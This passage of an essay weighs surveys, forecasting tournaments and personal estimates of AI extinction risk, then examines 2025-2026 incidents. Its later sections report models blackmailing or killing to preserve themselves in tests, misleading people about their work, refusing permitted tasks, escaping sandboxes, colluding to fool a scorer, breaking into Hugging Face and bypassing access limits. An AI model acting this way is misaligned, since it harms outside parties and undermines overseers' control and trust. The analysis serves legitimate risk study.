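| By 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

None of these is a forecast of extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, so an expert's probability of extinction should be lower than the figure in the table, unless they expect people to die out very slowly. The question also leaves out a future in which everyone survives but humans have no control.

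The last column is the fairest comparison with the near-certainty claim, because its estimates are for a world with very capable AI, and they still reach only 10%. But AI that matches the best humans isn't yet superintelligence, and the panelists had to judge for themselves whether superintelligence would follow.

The overall figures are low partly because the panel expects powerful AI to take a long time. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job around 2050, and the median superforecaster around 2047, assuming it comes this century. The same experts' figure of 5% by 2100 suggests that most of them don't think the risk is far higher in the decades after 2050, although someone with those dates could give 2% by 2050 and still think so.

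In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts made by AI models. Its dashboard gives the median forecast of four leading models, which on September 10 was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 for the same sort of catastrophe. For the later dates, these figures are between two and three times the experts'. The forecasts also differed between models, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks such forecasts deserve some trust because a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But a benchmark can only score questions whose outcomes are known, so it can't yet test forecasts of this catastrophe.

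Language models also learn from text that contains many people's estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, without specifying a date. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 human researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. If so, their answers are far from 241 independent estimates. The same may be true of the dashboard's four models.

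### What AI researchers answer

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers polled wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The news site Cybernews had questioned 103 people online between October 1 and 9, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten of them put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more.

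Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, and only 29.1% expected it to be bad, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. These answers are compatible, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe can still expect things to go well. Cybernews also asked whether self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years; 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Those ratings are hard to turn into a probability, since people call both a 5% chance and a 60% chance plausible. With only 103 respondents, sampling error alone could shift a result like "four in ten" by nine or ten points either way.

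AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs a much larger survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,052 replied. The median answer to the question Kauk later gave the models was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

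The question combines extinction with disempowerment, and the figures don't show how people divided their 10% between the two. A researcher who thought AI was 9% likely to take over permanently and 1% likely to kill everybody would have answered 10%. People often leave this detail out when they quote the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all".

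### Estimates from people in the field

Personal estimates became front-page news in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his view, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from present models low. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

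*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." He gave no percentage. People might survive such a loss of control, so he and Hubinger were talking about different events.

Others gave higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda, who has declined to give a number on other occasions, put the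 risk at 10% or more in an interview and called that absurdly high.

Ten percent recurs in these answers, but we shouldn't count each appearance as separate confirmation. Hubinger's figure was already in the news when Hinton called it reasonable, and language models learn from the published surveys. Ten percent is also a convenient round number for a risk that someone considers unlikely but still far too high. Hubinger and the median researcher disagree even though both say 10%. Hubinger means that everyone dies within ten years, while the median researcher's estimate has no deadline and includes futures in which people survive, so Hubinger is considerably more worried.

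### Four months of argument in 2022

The institute tested whether people would agree about such risks if they had time and a reason to argue. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, with 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, commented on one another's reasoning, and could earn money by persuading others. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few changed their minds.

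The median domain expert ended up with a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, against 1% for the median superforecaster. They differed most over AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the figures for AI alone:

| Caused by AI, by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

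The AI experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups thought most catastrophes would stop well short of extinction, which made up a quarter of the experts' figure for catastrophe and less than a fifth of the superforecasters'. If similar proportions held for the experts on the 2026 panel, their 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would imply about a 1% chance of extinction. This conversion is rough, because the ratio of two medians may differ from the typical expert's ratio, and the two groups of experts are different people.

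The tournament wasn't a very good test of whether argument can settle this question. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered waiting more than a week for feedback and arguing in comment threads with teammates they knew only by username. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up with 22 people, who were brought together because they disagreed. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

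### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts had been almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast.

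Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The institute calculated the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
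| Result on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

So the people with the best general records were the most surprised by AI. That is a good reason to distrust their dates for powerful AI, and may be a reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk, insofar as those assumed slow progress. The 2026 panel's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher in the rapid-progress scenario than in the slow one. As a rough adjustment, multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives about 2%, which is much more worrying but still far below 95%.

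Accuracy on short-term questions is a poor guide to whose estimate of extinction risk is right. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' scores on the 38 questions and their long-term forecasts. This is unsurprising, because someone can be excellent at predicting benchmark scores and have no idea what goals a superintelligence would have. The most and least worried participants also largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes will do little to show which group was right about extinction.

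Small probabilities are hard to check in any case. If all 38 questions had been about separate disasters, each with a true 3% chance of happening, there would still have been a 31% chance that none of them happened. A forecaster who had said 0.38% every time would then have looked right.

### Why the experts disagree

People who give very different estimates may be imagining different kinds of machine. Field (2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve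 itself as it becomes more advanced.

This helps explain why arguing about the final number achieves so little. Someone in the first cluster rejects the argument for near-certain doom before reaching the question of whether people could win a conflict. But 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the split is not over whether to care about them.

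Many respondents didn't know the arguments well. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gain resources. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas, so Field recommends that anyone explaining AI safety to researchers start with the basic concepts.

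That result might arise because worry about AI leads people to read about instrumental convergence, rather than the reverse. Similarly, people who can explain a religious doctrine in detail are more likely than others to believe it, partly because believers study it more. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship program, so the survey provides little evidence about safety researchers in general.

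### Who answers, and what they think the question is

People who choose to attend an event about the dangers of AI are especially likely to give high estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%. That is about ten times what AI researchers said in 2023, though the organizers worded the question slightly differently and asked it more than two years later.

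Expert samples are also self-selected. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, one commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that people who worry mainly about present-day harms would be unlikely to attend such a summit. The 2022 tournament had a milder version of this problem. About 42% of its experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major cause.

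Selection may bias AI Impacts' survey in either direction. Nine in ten of the researchers it contacted didn't respond, and nobody knows what most of them think. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If sceptics often react as he did, the survey's figures are too high. But the survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. Some of the most worried researchers work at those companies, so leaving them out could make the figures too low. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method.

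Small changes in a question can affect the answer more than who is asked. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparably bad outcome.

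The format of the answer can have an even larger effect. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Percentages seem to draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while odds make them think of lotteries. An employee of the institute, speaking in a personal capacity, thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, but another commenter pointed out that this doesn't tell us how much less. A small probability such as 0.4% or 3% may therefore depend partly on the format in which people were asked to answer.

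Survey answers also differ when the question doesn't mention extinction. When a survey let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their own concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one, though Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group worried about controlling future AI. A person can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about something else.

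### When a low forecast assumes that people will act

In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, optimists argue that most predicted disasters never happen because people, companies and governments fix problems as they appear. A low forecast based on this argument can't refute a claim about what would happen if nobody fixed the problems.

Safeguards can make a large difference to the answers. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chances of 24 kinds of harm from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. If things went on as usual, they thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. With practical safeguards, only five did. (These percentages look alarming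 next to the institute's panel, but the threshold is far lower.)

Someone who puts the overall risk of extinction at 5%, but agrees that superintelligence built by present methods would be 95% likely to kill everyone, must think there is only about a 5% chance that anybody will build it that way. A few forecasters may believe this. But the median expert on the 2026 panel gave only a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict even one AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting one release is a much smaller step than preventing superintelligence, so expecting a ban can't explain most of the low forecasts.

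### Whether the numbers are worth having

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these probabilities are guesses that shouldn't guide policy. In a 2024 essay, which they republished in October 2026, they write that everyone would ask for evidence if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. But they argue that people accept numbers about AI because most of the probabilities people see elsewhere come from a tested method.

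Their objection is partly political. A government that restricts people's freedom has to justify itself to those who disagree. If it bans companies from publishing their models openly, for example, it owes the people who would have benefited a better reason than somebody's guess. AI as Normal Technology accepts forecasting in general and doesn't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable.

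He and Kapoor are right that stating a risk as a percentage doesn't make the estimate reliable, and that a minister who quotes "10%" as if an engineer had measured it is misleading the public. But their argument applies just as much to a minister who says the risk is 0.1%, and a government that does nothing is still making a judgment about the danger.

The economist Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, says people make predictions for conversation, for attention and to improve their reputations, and only sometimes to help anyone make a decision. The usual way to hold forecasters to account is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but this is little use when the event is human extinction. He also describes planners at a computer company who carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want but never asked what form it would take. Their company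 made mainframes, and the demand shifted to laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast would have left them unprepared. Harford suspects that swapping estimates of doom may be a way to avoid serious conversations about AI.

That can happen, but numbers can also start those conversations. Both groups in the institute's follow-up could have agreed that AI "poses some risk", but their figures of 20% and 0.12% show that one group thought the danger more than 150 times greater than the other did. A gap that large is a reason to ask which step in the argument causes it.

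Forecasters can also tie their views on extinction to smaller events whose outcomes will be known. Harford sees this as an advantage of the institute's dashboard, which covers losses of money and life far short of a global catastrophe. On the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, the experts think it is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies roughly a 30% chance of one by then.

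These questions need exact wording as well. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. This didn't count towards the forecast about restricting a release, because the company had already released them. If someone correctly forecast a $100 billion accident, we would learn more about how well they understand AI's failures in ordinary use than about whether a superintelligence would spare humanity, but that is still better than having no forecasts to check.

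### What the spread of opinion counts against

Few people who work on AI think AGI would almost certainly kill everyone. The middle 90% of researchers in 2023 gave answers between 0% and 70%, so at most about one in twenty went above 70%, let alone 95%. Near-certainty may well be more common among the public. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that in a Public First poll in six countries in September 2026, an average of 12% agreed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

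A defender of the near-certain view can reply that most researchers have never studied the argument, and Field's survey supports this. But AI safety leaders know the argument well, and most chose their work because they were worried. The 59 who answered in February still gave a median overall risk of 25%. Someone could hold that estimate and also put the risk at 95% if somebody builds superintelligence by present methods, but only if they thought there was about a one-in-four chance that anybody would. The group's median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. It would be odd if most of them expected AGI that soon and also thought that superintelligence would probably not follow by 2100.

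This makes Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence harder to justify for anyone who relies on other people's judgment, though it doesn't prove them wrong, because experts have been wrong together before. A reader might find their case convincing enough to put the conditional risk at 97%, but allow a 10% chance that well-informed people who would say 25% have judged it better. That reader's estimate should then be about 90%, which is below the 95% in the near-certainty claim.

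The same concession weakens extreme optimism much more. A sceptic who would otherwise put the risk at 1 in 10,000, but allows a one-in-ten chance that the people who say 10% are right, should put it at about 1%, a hundred times higher. Even the superforecasters of 2022, the most optimistic large group here, put the chance of extinction by AI this century at about 1 in 260, and they expected much slower progress than we have seen. The sceptic's one good reply is that people may say 1% or 10% only because they find smaller percentages awkward. But the worried experts have also given reasons for their concern, which the sceptic still has to answer.

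## What the behaviour of present AI systems can show

Nobody has a superintelligence to observe, which is partly why experts' estimates differ so much. But people can observe today's AI systems, and in 2025 and 2026 some of them threatened people in tests, cheated, and broke into other organizations' computers. How far this should move a credence depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule is:

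prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

Suppose you think a test is 60% likely to turn up some kind of misbehavior if superintelligence would kill everyone, and 30% likely if it wouldn't. Seeing the misbehavior should then double your odds that superintelligence would kill everyone, because the first probability is twice the second. If you think the misbehavior is 60% likely either way, even a shocking transcript of it shouldn't change your odds.

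Raising the probability of a claim from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 99% (odds of 99 to 1) takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 × 9, or 891. Ten findings that are each twice as likely if the claim is true than if it is false would be enough, because ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024. Reaching 95%, the floor for the near-certainty claim, takes a ratio of 171, or eight such findings.

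You can multiply the likelihood ratios of ten worrying incidents from 2026 only if each incident is still twice as likely if the claim of doom is true as if it is false, once you know about the others. Related incidents rarely meet that condition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and in each a mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. After the first case, the other three add little evidence, because more runs of a faulty test will probably go wrong in the same way whatever a superintelligence would do. If the first of ten related incidents has a ratio of 2 and each of the rest has a ratio of only 1.1, the combined ratio is about 4.7. That would raise someone's estimate from 10% to 34%,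 compared with 99% if all ten incidents were independent and had a ratio of 2.

Optimists can make the same mistake by counting each polite reply from a chatbot as independent evidence that superintelligence would be safe. Suppose a polite reply is 99.9% likely if superintelligence would be safe and 99% likely if it wouldn't. One reply hardly changes the odds of doom, but a thousand replies, counted as independent, would cut them about 8,500-fold. The replies aren't independent, because once you know that a company has trained a model to be polite, you should expect the next reply to be polite too.

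The weight of a finding also depends on which part of the extinction argument it supports. Suppose a reader thinks a superintelligence is 50% likely to be misaligned and, if it is, 30% likely to kill everyone because nobody manages to stop or correct it. They would then put the risk of extinction from misalignment at 15%. If the incidents completely convinced them that it would be misaligned, but taught them nothing else, their estimate would rise only to 30%. To be nearly certain of extinction, they would also need evidence that misalignment would cause a catastrophe and that people couldn't avoid it.

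### Whether anything could count against the theory

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that fits any observation. They want a theory of how training works that also makes predictions about weaker systems, and they can't find one in the pair's book. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to such evidence by saying that their theory was compatible with it all along.

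Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a similar complaint in a September 2026 report carried by Scripps News. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the same report that lawmakers need a chain of physical, measurable evidence. Soares answers that the choice of weapon doesn't much matter, because the AI he fears could start from almost nothing and develop better weapons than ours. That is consistent with his argument, but it means that showing one particular attack to be impractical gives him no reason to change his mind.

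Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's insistence that it is friendly is weak evidence about what goes on inside it, because its makers trained it until it talked that way. A weak system trained to seem friendly should seem friendly whether or not a superintelligence would kill everyone, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Harms thinks existing models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm, and says he wouldn't believe they were aligned even if every check for bad behavior found none.

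They are right about ordinary conversations, but if failing a test raises the odds of doom, passing it has to lower them. In the example with 60% and 30%, a model has a 40% chance of passing if superintelligence would kill everyone and a 70% chance if it wouldn't, so a pass should lower the odds of doom by about 43%. Yudkowsky and Soares do count failures as evidence. In their online supplement, they list cases of AIs blackmailing, cheating and flattering people, and say these look just like what their theory predicts. They can't then treat clean results from the same kinds of test as worthless.

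People who think doom is almost certain can fairly say that failing to observe a problem is sometimes much weaker evidence than observing it. If a certain failure is 2% likely on their view and 1% likely on the other, seeing it doubles the odds that they are right, while not seeing it lowers those odds by only about 1%. But anyone who makes this argument has to admit that the failure would be surprising on either view.

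Barnett and colleagues' argument is also hard to test. They say the bad behavior on the list is human rather than alien, since Hitler, for example, was a real person and an antisemite. But people have also lied, stolen, murdered and tried to conquer the world, so it's hard to think of anything an AI could do that would count as alien by this standard. Human motives wouldn't make a superintelligence safe, either. One commenter on their essay pointed out that a person who became superintelligent might also be a disaster, because nobody else shares all of that person's preferences.

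Another commenter thought it silly to demand experiments, because the dangerous behavior may be absent or trivial to correct until systems are very capable. An argument can justify worry before there is any data. But if present systems can't test the theory, their misbehavior isn't evidence for it, and all confidence in the theory has to come from the argument.

### What people predicted

Explaining an event afterwards is less impressive than predicting it. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't offer their story of Sable's unnoticed escape as a prediction, so they deserve only some of the credit for its likeness to what happened at OpenAI. Barnett and colleagues add that the two men did not foresee today's language models, or how easily such capable systems could be made to behave in a friendly way. Failing to foresee something is a milder fault than making a false prediction, but it does suggest that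 their theory isn't much of a guide to systems like these.

Barnett and colleagues were closer to right on one point than on another. In November 2025 they wrote that the most plausible risks were ones with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend). OpenAI later named reward hacking as a main cause of its July 2026 incident. Barnett and colleagues had also argued that developers make AI steadily easier to control by fixing the problems in each version. However, elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for that incident.

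According to Kinne's *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (2026), researchers at Anthropic made a third kind of prediction, that AI failures would look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They ran models many times on the same problems and found that the mistakes were more scattered on harder problems. If this held for superintelligence, it would weaken the case for extinction, because an AI without a stable aim would be less likely to carry out a long plan against humanity. Kinne objects that the method works only where there is a known right answer, and most of the situations that matter don't have one.

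The most accurate forecast came from METR, the testing organization. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how AI agents might go wrong inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that report, METR found that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without permission, but couldn't make them very robust. OpenAI's agents did roughly that four months later. METR made its forecast by studying present systems closely, without any theory of superintelligence.

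### Threats and lies in the laboratory

Yudkowsky and Soares's list includes blackmail by Claude Opus 4. It also includes several companies' models choosing, in a scenario Anthropic invented, to kill a person to preserve themselves. Newer models have done similar things. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival. In other tests, Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work. Anthropic had created extreme conditions to bring out such behavior. The same model also refused some permitted tasks because it judged them unethical.

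Results like these could also arise because the models misunderstood the task. A model may treat a contrived scenario as a story to finish, or as an exercise in which any action is allowed. If such confusion fully explains a result, the likelihood ratio is about one, because a weak system is just as likely to be confused whether or not a superintelligence would be deadly.

Anthropic used this explanation for the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. It had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which wasn't true. In a letter to Congress, the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts how the company later backed away from that statement. False information about the test surely explains part of what happened, but it can't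 explain a separate case in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions online.

Researchers can test whether confusion fully explains the behaviour. If it does, clearer instructions should stop the behaviour, and models should not continue after recognizing that they lack permission.

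The laboratory results show that misalignment occurs, at least under pressure. They are weak evidence about catastrophe, because the victims were fictional, and even weaker evidence about whether misalignment is unavoidable, because the researchers were trying to provoke it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents left the closed environment they were supposed to work in and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026).

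*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, found when they investigated the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason they gave was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans." They also misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI says that many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answer they needed, and that none of this raised their scores.

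Confusion about permission doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour. One agent reasoned that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized," but thought of its goal and carried on. A second agent paused over the same worry until another told it to go ahead. This is strong evidence that training can produce agents with aims their makers don't want. It also weakens a common reason to dismiss the danger, which is that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. Gowers says this was his main argument in early 2025. These agents kept working towards a forbidden goal for days, whether or not we call that wanting.

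But the incident is weaker evidence about extinction. Training had rewarded similar cheating, so even people who expect superintelligence to go well could have expected the agents to cheat. Suppose you thought such an incident was 80% likely by now if superintelligence would kill everyone, and 50% likely if it wouldn't. The ratio of those likelihoods is 1.6, so the incident would raise a 10% credence in extinction to about 15%, and a 95% credence to about 97%.

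The incident was also far from catastrophic. The agents took a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. They got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to stop. But their cooperation is more worrying for anyone who hopes, as Kraus does, that other AIs would help stop a rogue one. Hundreds of agents joined in without any person telling them to. Some refused because they thought the attack was wrong, and a few took destructive steps to prevent the transfer of private data, but they didn't stop the others.

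Most of the evidence on whether such failures are avoidable is encouraging. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. When it later tested the models with the standard ChatGPT setup, their tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognizing a broken task and stopping, an example of how developers could learn from failures that don't kill anyone.

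There are two reasons to be less optimistic. First, METR and Redwood didn't examine the safeguards, and OpenAI already knew what to look for when it estimated how well they would have worked. Second, although an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and the internet without permission in late May, the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was.

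A hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring when a single failure could be fatal. If agents misbehaved in 1% of runs, the improvement would reduce that to 1 in 10,000, or about ten failures in every 100,000 runs. OpenAI can recover from that many break-ins at a company like Hugging Face, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would recover from an attack by a superintelligence.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of the training of its newest models. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run while using smaller ones to gather more evidence that its models were aligned. It said this work had been costly and had delayed its research. This is evidence that a developer will accept a delay after noticing a failure, but it doesn't show whether the smaller runs would expose a model that knew how to behave well in tests.

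### Real websites and real forms

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have, ran commands on someone else's server, and reached data without the required payment or access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the real-world effects were minimal.

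These cases don't all have the same cause. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude looked for another way to finish a task when it should have stopped. That resembles the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and is a habit one would expect from training on difficult tasks. But Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted one form several times because it expected another confirmation page. It also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder, apparently because it was making up example text for a practice task. Such mistakes about web pages are not evidence that an AI has dangerous goals.

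*Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from the model's own account of them. This limits how much innocent-looking reasoning should reassure people and how much sinister-looking reasoning should alarm them.

The October cases show again that models do things their makers don't want, but they have almost no bearing on whether AI would cause a catastrophe. They give mixed evidence on whether people can prevent such behaviour. Anthropic's new protections blocked every reported case when it tested them, but it already knew about those cases. The false tip went undiscovered from July 18 to September 28, a delay the police called "unacceptable."

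It is also hard to know how rare serious incidents are. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as bad as the four it knew about. An estimate of one in 120 million would be too low, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, without which a break-in was impossible. The Los Angeles Times reports a sharp rise in incidents of lost control during 2026. Part of any such rise will come from the growing number of agents at work and from companies looking harder for incidents.

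### Low risk for now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models as "low". This was higher than earlier ratings. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible."

METR's review of the new rating came out in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also weren't confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk. Their review was fairly light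 and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but didn't remove anything.

This review gives neither optimists nor pessimists much reason to change their estimate of the odds of extinction. An optimist might quote it as showing that experts find the risk low, but both sides expect systems too weak to cause a catastrophe not to cause one, and a superintelligence would by definition not be weak. A pessimist might quote it as showing that experts can't rule out misalignment, which is very different from finding it.

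The reassurance may not last long either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

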